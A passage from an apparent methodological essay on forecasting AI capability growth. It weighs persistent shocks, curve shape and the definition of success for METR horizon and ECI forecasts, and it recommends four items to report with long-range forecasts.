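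A rough calculation can show how much persistence might matter. It uses permanent shocks to the horizon with a standard deviation of either half a doubling or one doubling per half-year. The larger figure is close to the ECI's ratio of shock size to average gain. The data end with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. At the linear curve's doubling time of 4.3 months, the shocks translate into months as follows.

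| Source of uncertainty (standard deviation) | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the three curves' central dates | 4 months | 13 months |
| Permanent shocks of half a doubling | 5 months | 8 months |
| Permanent shocks of one doubling | 10 months | 16 months |

The linear curve's 14-month interval for the date of a one-month horizon would widen to about 24 months with the smaller shocks and about 42 with the larger ones. Persistence could therefore matter at least as much as the choice of curve for that date. The choice of curve becomes more important further ahead, because the curves separate at an increasing rate while the effect of accumulated shocks grows only with the square root of time.

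The definition of success can matter more than either. Requiring 80% success on a randomly chosen task moves the linear forecast for a one-month horizon from September 2028 to October 2030. That shift is disputed, since the reanalysis puts current 80% horizons at roughly a tenth of METR's figures, but a statistician who does some work with METR commented that a similar model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's.

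For the ECI, the shape of the curve affects the central forecast much more than persistence does. A quadratic fitted to the seven scores predicts 207.5 for mid-2028, about 20 points above the straight line, and crosses 180 in the spring of 2027. It reduces the squared deviations by about a third, which is not statistically significant, and its 95% interval is ±42 points. Much of the curvature comes from the flat second half of 2023.

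The quadratic predicts 173.2 for December 2026, about five points above the other two models. The next score will therefore be better evidence about curvature than about persistence, although one score will not settle either question. Until more scores arrive, varying only the shock model will understate the uncertainty about the central forecast, and varying only the curve will understate the width around each central forecast.

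### Reporting the forecast

Forecasters can make these choices visible by publishing four things with every long-range forecast.

1. **The sampling rule.** This covers the dates, the edition of the data, any transformation and whether the series keeps only record-setting models. For the ECI example, the forecaster should disclose that the seventh value comes from a later edition than the first six.

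2. **Both tests.** The forecaster should give each statistic with its critical value, the trend terms and the number of lags, and state how much power each test had. For the ECI, neither had much.

3. **At least two error models.** For the ECI, that means publishing the fixed-line and random-walk ranges side by side, or a mixture with stated weights if readers need a single range. The forecaster should also add at least one other curve, such as the quadratic.

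4. **Coverage in hindcasts.** The forecaster should report how many past outcomes fell inside the intervals and how many of those forecasts overlap. Even with 150 years of data, Lunsford and West had at most ten non-overlapping ten-year forecasts per series. For the ECI, the 90% intervals of both models contained all three one-step outcomes. That would happen 73% of the time if the true coverage were 90%, and still 34% of the time if it were only 70%. The report should list the two-year hindcast as well. Its 90% intervals also contained the outcome, but only because three scores gave ranges of ±40 points for the line and ±65 for the random walk.
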